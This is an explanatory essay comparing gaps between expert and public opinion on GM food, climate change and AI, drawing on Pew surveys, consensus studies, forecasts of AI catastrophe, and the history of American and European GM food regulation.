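# When the public fears a technology more, or less, than experts do: GM food, climate change and AI policy

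## Two disputes in which scientists and the public disagreed

Since the 1980s, scientists and the public in North America and Europe have disagreed about the risks of genetically modified (GM) food and climate change. Many people feared that GM food was unsafe to eat, and went on fearing it after scientific bodies had reviewed the evidence and found no added danger to health. Climate scientists, by contrast, were worried about climate change long before most voters were. Both disputes produced laws, campaigns and decades of polling. That record is useful now that governments are deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), although AI experts disagree among themselves about the danger far more than climate scientists do about the cause of warming.

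### What GM food is, and what the assessments found

GM food comes from organisms whose genes scientists have changed by genetic engineering, usually by inserting a gene from elsewhere. Biologists developed the technique in the 1970s, and farmers have grown GM crops commercially since the mid-1990s. The technique can in principle give a plant many different traits, but two account for nearly all the GM crops grown. The first lets a crop survive a herbicide, most often glyphosate, so that a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. The second makes the plant poisonous to certain insects, using a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that produces a protein which disrupts cells in the insect's gut. In 2015 fewer than ten crops came with either trait, but they covered about 12% of the world's planted cropland, including 83% of the land under soybeans. Newer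 methods such as CRISPR, which often add no foreign gene, produce plants usually called gene-edited; EU law calls the methods "new genomic techniques".

The fullest American review is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), published by the National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that advise the US government on science. Its 20-member committee heard 80 presenters and read more than 700 documents and comments. To assess health effects, the committee examined chemical comparisons of GM and ordinary crops, animal feeding experiments, and livestock health records from before and after GM feed was introduced. It also compared disease trends in North America and western Europe. Americans and Canadians have eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, while western Europeans mostly have not, so if the food caused cancer, obesity or kidney disease, the trends should have diverged. The committee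 found no such divergence, and concluded that no one had detected a higher risk to health from the GM foods then on sale than from their conventional counterparts.

The committee acknowledged that this evidence has limits. Standard feeding trials use few animals and can miss a real effect. The population data contain several sources of bias, and the committee had to rely on them because nobody had done long-term case-controlled studies. No animal test predicts whether a new protein will trigger allergies in people. Any new food, GM or not, may have subtle effects that escape careful scrutiny.

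European research had similar results. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) summarized 50 projects, following a 2001 volume on 81 earlier ones. Its editors' main conclusion, based on the work of more than 130 projects and more than 500 research groups over 25 years, was that GM organisms are "not per se more risky" than, for example, conventional plant breeding. The book's legal notice attributes its views to the authors, not the Commission. Later EU-funded feeding trials of a GM maize, two lasting 90 days and one lasting a year, also showed no toxicologically relevant effects, according to *Transparent methods for GMO impact assessment*, published by CORDIS, the Commission's research news service.

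The American and European conclusions are similar but differ in scope. The Commission's editors were writing about genetic modification as a method. The American committee judged only particular foods on the market and refused to generalize, because a crop with altered nutrients would probably have different effects from one that survives weedkiller. A person could therefore accept the committee's 2016 finding in full and still want regulators to test new GM crops.

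The National Academies also left a good deal open:

- **Herbicides.** Expert bodies disagreed about glyphosate. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic to humans; the European Food Safety Authority then judged a cancer risk unlikely. Meanwhile weeds in many places had evolved resistance to it.
- **Ecology.** The committee found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but it added that long-term change is hard to assess. Researchers had not shown that glyphosate, by killing milkweed, caused the decline of monarch butterflies. They had not agreed to rule it out either.
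- **Seeds and ownership.** Institutions with money and lawyers can use patents to limit what small farmers and plant breeders may do, a problem that also exists with conventional seed. The committee wanted research on whether concentration among seed companies was changing prices. Nor had the United States settled who pays when GM traits turn up by accident in a neighbour's non-GM harvest.

The committee found that GM traits had protected yields where pests were bad, but it found no sign in US government data that they had sped up the long-run growth of American yields.

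### What the climate consensus covers

A scientific consensus is broad agreement among specialists on a question of fact. The core of the consensus on climate is that the Earth has warmed and that human activity, mostly burning fossil fuels, is the main cause.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to assess published research, has stated with growing confidence that humans are warming the climate. In 2013 it said it was "extremely likely", meaning at least 95% certain, that human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* calls it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Governments have to approve this text, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, a comparison of the two summaries, quotes the climate scientist Ed Hawkins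 as saying that every government agreed to the wording.

The two sentences differ in content as well as in confidence. The 2021 sentence drops "dominant", so on its own it leaves open how much of the warming humans caused. They caused nearly all of it. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) updated the IPCC's figures using the IPCC's methods. They found that the decade 2016–2025 was 1.26 °C warmer than the late 19th century, and that humans caused 1.24 °C of that warming (plausible range 1.0 to 1.5 °C). For 2025 alone, they put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C.

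Agreement on harm is also strong. The National Academies (2025) called the evidence that greenhouse gases damage Americans' health and welfare "beyond scientific dispute". Much else is uncertain, including how the climate will change in a given region and how likely an ice sheet is to collapse. The IPCC says that if the world is to hold warming at any chosen level, it must cut carbon dioxide emissions to at least net zero. Physical science cannot determine which level to choose or who should pay for reaching it.

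### How researchers measure agreement

To find out what scientists think, a committee can read the evidence and write an assessment, as the National Academies and the IPCC do. Researchers can also survey scientists or count what they publish. Climate researchers have done a lot of both, partly because opponents of climate policy kept claiming that the science was unsettled.

The best-known count dates from 2013, when John Cook and colleagues went through 11,944 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming. Of those that did, 97% endorsed a human cause, and "97% of scientists" became the stock example of a consensus message, a statement telling people how many experts agree on something. (The 97% was, strictly, a share of papers.)

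Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, brought the count up to November 2020. Their search returned 88,125 papers, from which they drew 3,000 at random. They rated each abstract without seeing its authors or journal, and threw out 282 that were not about climate science. Of the remaining 2,718, four were sceptical of a human cause. So the share of papers that did not dissent was

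1 − 4/2,718 = 99.85%.

That figure includes 1,869 abstracts that took no position, which were counted as agreement. Excluding them, as Cook's team did, leaves 845 endorsements and the same four rejections, or 99.53% agreement. Lynas and colleagues prefer the first method. Geologists seldom restate that they accept plate tectonics, and it would be odd for someone who doubted the human role to publish study after study on the effects of climate change without ever mentioning that doubt. This reasoning seems right to me for most such papers, though it infers researchers' views from what they left unsaid.

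They also searched specifically for sceptical papers. An algorithm identified words that had been common in the sceptical papers of Cook's sample, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and used them to rank all 88,125 papers. The team read the 1,000 ranked most likely to be sceptical and found 28 that were. The method covers only abstracts, and deciding what an abstract implies takes judgement, but no plausible correction for these limits would add enough sceptical papers to show a divided field.

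Surveys of scientists give similar results. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) found that between 91% and 100% of Earth scientists agreed that humans are causing global warming, and agreement generally rose with expertise. Of 153 confirmed climate experts, 151 (98.7%) agreed.

### The two cases in ten lines

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | The US government divides the oversight of biotechnology among existing agencies. |
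| 1988 | The United Nations sets up the IPCC. |
| 1996 | Large-scale planting of GM crops begins in the United States. |
| 2001 | The European Commission publishes its first review of GM safety research. |
| 2009 | The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finds that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. |
| 2010 | The Commission's second review finds GM organisms no riskier in themselves than conventional breeding. |
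| 2016 | The National Academies find no higher health risk from the GM foods on sale. |
| 2021 | The IPCC calls human influence on warming "unequivocal". |
| 2025 | The EPA proposes to rescind its 2009 finding; the National Academies reply that the evidence has grown stronger. |
| 2026 | The EPA repeals the finding. |

### Gaps, polarization and legitimacy

The expert gap on a question is the percentage of the public who hold a view minus the percentage of experts who hold it. If 50% of the public and 10% of scientists think a food is unsafe, the gap is +40 percentage points. If 50% of the public and 95% of scientists think humans are warming the planet, the gap is −45 points. The sign depends on how the question is worded, so a gap is hard to interpret without the wording.

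The party gap is calculated the same way within the American public, as the share of Democrats who hold a view minus the share of Republicans who do. Polarization is the growth of that gap over time. If the parties were 20 points apart on a question in 2000 and are still 20 points apart today, they are divided on it but have not polarized. A common explanation for polarization is that people form their opinions using party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leaders stand.

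Regulators also distinguish between risk assessment, which is estimating how likely and how bad a harm is, and risk management, which is deciding what to do about it. For Bt crops, for example, biologists assessed the chance that insects would evolve resistance to the toxin. The US government then managed that risk by requiring farmers to keep refuges, patches of non-Bt plants where susceptible insects survive and mate with the rare resistant ones.

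Whether people put up with such a rule depends partly on its regulatory legitimacy, meaning whether they accept it as rightful. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues in *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy* (2007) that legitimacy serves to secure voluntary compliance when those in authority do something unwelcome. He had earlier distinguished two sources of it. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say, as when Swiss voters in 2005 backed a five-year ban on growing GM crops. Output legitimacy comes from a rule working. The refuges are a fair example, since insects were slow to evolve resistance where farmers kept refuges and the plants made enough toxin. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2013) added the process in between, which she called "throughput": whether officials make the rule openly, accountably and after listening to those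 it affects. The EPA's call for public comments before it rescinded its climate finding was part of this process. A rule can do well on one count and badly on another. For example, a ban that voters chose has input legitimacy even if it prevents no harm.

### Facts and acceptability

Much of the public's opposition in these two disputes did not rest on claims of fact, so it is too simple to say that the public was wrong. That description fits only factual beliefs that the evidence counts against, such as the beliefs that GM maize causes autism and that the sun explains recent warming.

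People can reject a technology or policy without making a scientific mistake. A shopper might accept every health finding in the National Academies' 2016 report on GM crops but refuse GM soy because she dislikes patents on seeds or thinks farmers already spray too much. A commuter might accept the IPCC's account of warming but vote against a fuel tax because he cannot afford it. Many of the claims people brought to the National Academies' GM committee were about whether governments and companies had chosen appropriate legal or social strategies. The committee cited a 1996 warning from the National Research Council that a purely technical risk assessment can be accurate but address the wrong questions.

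Some objections concerned the experts themselves. The campaign site GMWatch carried a complaint from the German group Testbiotech that a handful of people in the same networks dominated publicly funded research on the risks of GM plants. Testbiotech wanted research independent of industry, so more feeding trials by the same people would not have met its demand, whatever the results.

Facts and values are not always easy to separate, though, and not every mistaken belief reflects a person's values. Members of the public told the GM committee that they feared cancer, allergies and autism, which are factual worries. Values and interests can also affect what people believe about the facts. A person who expects to lose from a carbon tax has a reason to hope the science is mistaken, and may come to believe it is. Some uncertainty also remains after experts have studied the evidence. The committee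 could not rule out subtle long-term effects of GM food, and the IPCC cannot rule out the collapse of an ice sheet. Specialists are the right people to estimate how large such risks are, but a toxicologist or a climate modeller should have no more say than anyone else in how much risk to accept, and in exchange for what.

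## Surveys that put the same questions to experts and the public

To measure the gap between expert and public opinion, pollsters must ask both groups the same question in the same words at about the same time. Few have done so, partly because there is no complete list of experts to sample from. For GM food and climate change, the standard source is *Attitudes and Beliefs on Science and Technology Topics* (2015) by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization. Pew telephoned 2,002 adults in August 2014, then surveyed 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society, online.

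### GM food and climate change in 2014

On GM food, the pollsters asked whether eating it is generally safe or unsafe. Among adults, 37% said safe and 57% unsafe, while 88% of the scientists said safe. On climate, respondents chose among three statements: that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity such as burning fossil fuels, that it is warming mostly because of natural patterns, or that there is no solid evidence of warming. Half of the adults and 87% of the scientists chose human activity. The expert gaps are therefore

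GM food is safe to eat: 37 − 88 = −51 points

Climate change is mostly human-caused: 50 − 87 = −37 points.

The adults were more worried than the scientists about GM food and less worried about the climate. Both gaps are still negative because each is based on the answer that most scientists gave, and a negative gap means only that a smaller share of adults gave that answer.

To compare fears, an analyst has to decide beforehand which answer to each question expresses more worry, and always count that one. A positive gap then means that the public is more worried than the experts. For GM food the more worried answer is "unsafe". At most 12% of the scientists can have chosen it, against 57% of the public, so the gap is at least +45 points. For climate it is still "mostly human activity", since people who blame nature or see no warming have less reason to want emissions cut, and the gap stays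 at −37. A question about seriousness measures worry more directly. In the AAAS survey, 77% of scientists called climate change a very serious problem, against a third of adults in a separate 2013 poll, a gap of about −44.

Flipping the sign of −51 would have given +51, which is too high because 6% of the adults gave neither answer. This hardly matters for GM food, but it matters a great deal for AI, where far more people are unsure.

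Pew Research Center compared the views of scientists and the public on 13 topics, and the public was not consistently more fearful. Fewer adults than scientists favoured building nuclear power plants (45% compared with 65%), but more favoured increased fracking for oil and gas (39% compared with 31%). Not everyone who called GM food unsafe thought they were contradicting science. In the survey, 67% of adults thought scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops.

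### More hope among AI experts, more doubt among the public

Ten years later the center did the same for AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared a nationally representative sample of 5,410 adults with 1,013 U.S.-based experts who had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences. Both surveys date from the second half of 2024.

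Some of the results appear below, with the 2014 figures for comparison. A plus means the public is more worried than experts are.

| More worried answer | Adults | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food is unsafe to eat (Pew Research Center) | 57% | 12% or less | +45 or more |
| Warming is mostly human-caused (Pew Research Center) | 50% | 87% | −37 |
| AI will harm me more than benefit me (McClain and colleagues) | 43% | 15% | +28 |
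| AI will mean fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% | +25 |
| AI will mean fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% | −29 |
| AI is very or extremely likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% | +15 |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | −4 |

The question about personal harm also let people answer that AI was more likely to benefit them. Only 24% of adults chose that answer, against 76% of experts, a gap of −52 points. The same question therefore yields a gap of 28 points or 52, depending on which answer the analyst reports. The two gaps differ in size because 33% of adults were not sure, compared with 9% of experts. Other questions followed the same pattern. Adults were 20 points more likely than experts to expect a negative effect on the country over 20 years (35% against 15%), but 39 points less likely to expect a positive one (17%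 against 56%). They were also 57 points less likely to think AI would very probably make people more productive. Much of the difference between the two groups comes from the experts' optimism, which few other Americans share, and a headline about the public's fear of AI leaves this out.

Whether AI will benefit someone personally also depends on the person, whereas the safety of a GM food is largely the same for everyone. A machine-learning researcher who expects to gain from AI and a cashier who expects to lose may both be right, so the gap is not evidence that either group is mistaken.

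The questions about jobs are closer to a shared question of fact, and the gap between experts and the public varies by occupation. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers. Experts were much more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers. They were also more pessimistic about lawyers, with 38% expecting fewer jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The public was more worried about teachers and musicians.

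The center has since repeated only the survey of the public. Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 5,119 adults in February 2026. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 16% expected AI to be good for society and 40% bad, while 23% expected a positive effect on themselves and 31% a negative one. By June 2026, according to SSRS, the company that ran the 2024 fieldwork, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, compared with 51% and 11% in 2024. Public opinion on that question has therefore changed little, but the expert figures are two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

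### Agreeing on the forecast, disagreeing on the rules

Although the two groups differed widely on AI's benefits in 2024, they had similar concerns about government regulation. When McClain and colleagues asked whether people worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 58% of adults and 56% of experts said not far enough. Since 76% of the experts expected to gain from AI, at least 32% of them must have both expected to gain and worried about lax regulation.

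An older comparison is consistent with this. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 technology workers in April and May 2021 about six uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, predictive policing and weapons. The technology workers favoured using AI more than the public did, but they did not favour regulating it more. People who saw benefits in AI, for themselves or for society, tended to support its use, but this did not drive their support for governing it. The statistical model assumes that perceived benefits shape support and not the reverse, so it cannot prove the direction of cause. The finding could still help explain the 2024 answers, because people can expect AI to bring benefits and also want it regulated.

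Experts and the public can also make similar forecasts but disagree about policy. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 published AI researchers and 825 adults when AI systems might come to feel and perceive. Their forecasts were nearly the same, and the median respondent in each group gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2050. But 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers, and 41% of the public thought developers should never choose to build them, compared with 17% of the researchers.

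Experts and the public can have different expectations of AI but want similar policies. In 2024, experts were more optimistic than voters, but a politician who guessed each group's views on regulation from that alone would have been wrong about both.

### Extinction and loss of control

AI gets compared with nuclear weapons because of the fear that people will lose control of advanced systems and die out or be left permanently powerless. None of the questions so far covers this fear. Experts disagree with each other about it at least as much as they disagree with the public.

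*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey, which collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question, put to 1,321 of them, asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave much higher estimates. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, a range quoted in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

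Newer figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys, which put the same questions to computer scientists, economists and technologists as to members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by then. Panellists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would provoke protective laws before anything so deadly could happen.

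Named researchers have given much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several for the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not agree to slow down. These are second-hand quotations from people who chose to speak out, so they show how high informed estimates go but not how common such estimates are.

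The forecasting panel also considered a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. These are median forecasts, not shares of people, but they show the public less alarmed than experts on this question, although it was more alarmed than experts about "major harm to humans" in the 2024 surveys.

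Several things could explain the reversal. Respondents may take "major harm" to mean something far worse than 50 deaths, a toll that one failure in a power grid or a hospital network could reach. The surveys also sampled different experts. The panel's public members expect slower progress than the experts do, and people who expect AI to stay weak for another decade have less to fear from it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the public members thought AI would not reliably complete eight-hour software tasks until 2037, while the median expert said 2030. Whatever the reason, the harm in question determines whether Americans fear AI more than experts do.

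### Why the public cannot be ahead or behind

The gap between experts and the public is easy to interpret on climate change because nearly all experts agree that humans are warming the planet. An adult who doubts this disagrees with a scientific finding, so researchers can measure how far public opinion is from that finding and whether the gap is shrinking.

AI experts have no such common position on catastrophe. McClain and colleagues found that 20% of the experts they surveyed thought major harm to humans very or extremely likely within 20 years, 30% thought it somewhat likely and 46% unlikely. Among the public, 35% thought it very or extremely likely, a gap of +15 points, but both groups are divided and the gap doesn't show which is nearer the truth. A voter can cite hundreds of published researchers whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or 1%.

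No body of specialists has found advanced AI safe, and no assessment has established that it will lead to disaster. People who compare AI with GM food suggest that experts have found it safe and the public hasn't heard, while those who compare it with climate change suggest that voters are slow to react to a disaster science has established. Experts do agree more on nearer harms. Most of them worry about inaccurate information, and the 2026 panel thought a serious accident or attack involving AI more likely than not by mid-century. Most forecasts also fall well short of certainty that AI will or won't cause extinction.

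### Where the experts' arguments part

More research would do little to resolve experts' disagreements about AI if they disagreed because they wanted different things. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including some left unspoken. The study sorted these premises into five types: facts about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgements. It then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one and looked for premises that contradicted each other. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it would remain after the others had been settled.

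Conclusions about existential risk, meaning extinction or a comparable disaster, were optimistic in 87 cases and pessimistic in 106. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the root disagreements, forecasts 25.7%, present facts 19.0% and values 11.1%. Facts formed more than a third of the guests' premises, but only about half that share of their root disagreements.

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks the danger from AI is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligent machine permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI capability to grow gradually enough for engineers to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks the history of countermeasures would be irrelevant because the first serious failure could be the last.

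Disagreements about other AI risks have different roots. In the debate over jobs, 47.8% of the roots were differing forecasts, mostly because the two sides disagree about whether AI will create new work as earlier machines did. Guests discussing AI companions argued more about what counts as a real relationship, though that part of the sample was small.

Podcast guests are not a sample of AI experts, and people state their values less often than their facts, so the models may have missed some conflicts of value. But two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. Earlier work using a different method also supports the study's finding. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an exercise in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields,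 put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured discussion produced little convergence, and that this dispute, too, was mainly about causal models and forecasts.

Evidence can in principle settle disagreements of this kind, so they are easier to resolve than disagreements over values. But much of the relevant evidence concerns systems that nobody has built, and nobody wants to test whether a catastrophic failure is recoverable.

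### Who counts as an expert

The gap between experts and the public also depends on which experts are surveyed. AAAS members come from every discipline, so most of them are not specialists in crop genetics or climate. An astronomer, for example, judges GM maize as an educated outsider who trusts how scientific assessments work.

This weakness has little effect on the results for climate change and GM food. Among AAAS members whose main field was earth science, 89% said climate change was mostly human-caused, two points more than among all members. Replacing the AAAS scientists with the confirmed climate experts in the 2021 survey, 98.7% of whom agreed on a human cause, widens the gap from −37 to about −49 points, leaving aside differences in wording and date. The gap on GM food would reverse only if fewer than 37% of specialists thought it safe, and nothing in the National Academies' review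 suggests that.

The choice of experts matters more for AI. McClain and colleagues identified 8,377 people from the programmes of conferences ranging from NeurIPS, a research meeting, to the AI in Finance Summit, and about 12% of them completed the survey. Of those respondents, 40% were students, 74% were men and 66% worked at universities. Only 21% worked for companies, so the sample was not mainly people selling AI. Among company experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of university experts. The difference by gender was larger, at 63% of men and 36% of women. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the experts would have expected a positive effect, and the gap between experts and the public would have shrunk from 39 points to about 33.

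On trust in the industry, the type of expert decides whether there is a gap at all. About 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among university experts the share was 60%, and among company experts 39%. A reader who took academics as the experts would report that the public agreed with them almost exactly. A reader who took industry staff would report a gap of +20 points and perhaps a public in need of reassurance. (Some academics have industry funding or hope for a job in a laboratory, so the university group is not wholly independent either.)

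O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 425 technology workers, all master's students on an online computer science course who had just finished a class in AI. They knew more about AI than most people, but few would call them experts on how to govern weapons.

Estimates of catastrophe vary most with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the 2023 researchers' survey to the audience of a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, the median listener chose the 40% to 60% band. The wording had changed slightly and two years had passed since the researchers' survey, but people who attend a talk about extinction are also more likely than most to be worried about it.

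| Group asked | Outcome | Median or group estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Concerned specialists (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mainly superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
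| Harvard audience (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

The rows cover different outcomes, so they are not strictly comparable, but differences in wording cannot plausibly explain a range from 0.12% to 50%. It is also unclear whose estimate deserves the most weight. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but that does not make them good at predicting wars or legislation. Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a record on extinction.

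Forecasts about jobs raise the same problem in a milder form, since the people who build language models are not the people who study labour markets. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports separate forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public, so a reader can see which experts the public differs from.

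## How European and American law answered the fear of GM food

In 2014 American farmers could legally plant 115 GM crops, while European farmers could plant one (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015, *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*). Scientific bodies on both continents had reached similar conclusions about safety. The laws differed partly because American officials judged a new food by what it contained while European officials judged it by how breeders had made it, and partly because Europeans first heard of GM food at an unusually bad time.

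### Old laws for a new product in the United States

In June 1986, years before anyone sold a GM crop, the Reagan White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It contained no new law, because officials reasoned that a plant's risk depends on its traits, such as whether it is toxic or spreads like a weed, and that existing laws dealt with toxic and weedy plants. This is called regulation by product, as opposed to regulation by process. The Department of Agriculture took charge of plants that might harm other plants, the EPA of plants that make their own insecticide, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of food safety.

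In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat GM food like any other food. Companies could consult the agency before selling a new GM product, and in practice they did, but the law did not require it. They also did not have to label the product unless it differed from the ordinary version in some important way, such as by containing a new allergen.

In practice the product principle had gaps. The Department of Agriculture had powers over plant pests, and most GM plants fell under those powers only because developers had used DNA from a bacterium or virus that infects plants. In 2011 the garden company Scotts made a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass without any such DNA, and the department concluded that it had no authority over the grass.

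GM food entered American shops with little fuss. A slow-ripening tomato went on sale in 1994 but soon failed. GM soy and maize followed in 1996, mostly as oil, syrup and animal feed. They were mixed with the conventional harvest and unlabelled. A serious lapse came in 2000, when a GM maize turned up in taco shells. The EPA had allowed it only in animal feed because it might cause allergies. Companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who had reported reactions and found no sign that the maize protein had caused them.

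This system did fairly well on output, since the National Academies later found no added harm to health from the foods it let through. Its input legitimacy was poor. Congress never voted on whether Americans wanted GM food, and the only easy way for shoppers to avoid it was to buy organic. The White House had invited comments on a draft of the framework, but the FDA's food reviews were voluntary and relied on the companies' own data.

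Pressure for labels eventually came from the states. Voters in California, Washington and Oregon narrowly rejected labelling measures between 2012 and 2014, after food and seed companies paid for large campaigns against them. Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in 2014 that took effect on 1 July 2016. National food companies did not want a different label for every state, and some had already begun to label their products across the country. Within a month of Vermont's law taking effect, Congress passed a federal law that overrode it.

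The federal law requires companies to disclose "bioengineered" food, but lets them choose between words, a symbol and a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The Department of Agriculture's 2018 rules also exempted refined sugar and oil in which laboratories can't detect modified DNA, and a large part of the GM crop reaches Americans in that form. Elected representatives had voted on the question, twenty years after the first large harvests, but campaigners for labels regarded the result as a defeat because it let companies replace a plain statement on the packet with a code that many shoppers would never scan.

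### Mad cow disease, soybeans and a potato

Europe's first law on releasing GM organisms, from 1990, required every genetically engineered plant to get its own approval, whatever its traits. The law caused little conflict at first. In early 1996, British supermarkets began selling clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well.

A food scandal unrelated to genetic engineering then broke in Britain. Ministers had insisted for years that people could safely eat beef from herds with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. On 20 March 1996 they announced that BSE had probably given ten people a fatal brain disease. Two weeks later the European Commission approved imports of a herbicide-tolerant soybean from the American company Monsanto. The first cargoes arrived that autumn, already mixed with conventional beans, so food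 manufacturers could not separate the two.

*Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) used a 1999 survey of 16,082 people to examine what Europeans objected to. They supported genetic engineering for medicines and were roughly neutral about GM crops, but they opposed GM food. If fear for the environment had been the main cause, the crops should have been as unpopular as the food. Gaskell suggested that BSE and other scares had made people sensitive about what they ate. The link to BSE is an informed guess, because the survey did not test it directly. Gaskell thought the crucial concern was that missing labels had taken away people's choice. Gaskell also noted that first-generation GM foods offered shoppers no obvious benefit, whereas people accepted some risk from medicines because they could see the benefit.

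In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats had grown less and had weaker immune systems after eating potatoes engineered with a snowdrop gene. He had not yet published the work. His institute suspended him within days, and in 1999 reviewers for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, found the experiments too flawed to support any conclusion. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, printed some of the results anyway that October. No company was selling the potatoes, but people who already suspected a cover-up saw the institute's silencing of Pusztai as proof.

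Supermarkets reacted faster than governments. A small British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace promised to remove GM ingredients from its products. Larger rivals followed, mostly to protect their market position rather than for safety reasons, according to Gaskell. Members of Gaskell's focus groups took this as confirmation that GM food was unsafe: "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us." Among Europeans with a settled view, the share opposed to GM food rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999.

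### A halt without a law, then strict rules

The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until 2004. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. No statute authorized the halt. It had strong input legitimacy, because elected governments were responding to worried voters, but the process was hard to defend, because companies had a legal right to a decision on their applications and did not get one.

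The EU used the interval to rewrite the law. Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 rules for releasing GM organisms into the environment. It required a fuller assessment of environmental risk before approval, monitoring afterwards, and a new decision within ten years. In 2002 the EU founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks separately from the politicians and officials who manage them. BSE was the main reason, since British ministers had been responsible for both judging the danger and protecting the beef trade.

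Two regulations of September 2003 addressed the five ministers' requests. Each company in the food chain had to pass on a record of GM ingredients to the next. Food had to carry a label if more than 0.9% of any ingredient came from an approved GM crop. This applied even to refined oil with no detectable modified DNA. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed needed no label, although most imported GM soy went into feed. European shoppers could therefore easily avoid GM oil but had little means of knowing whether their meat came from animals raised on GM feed.

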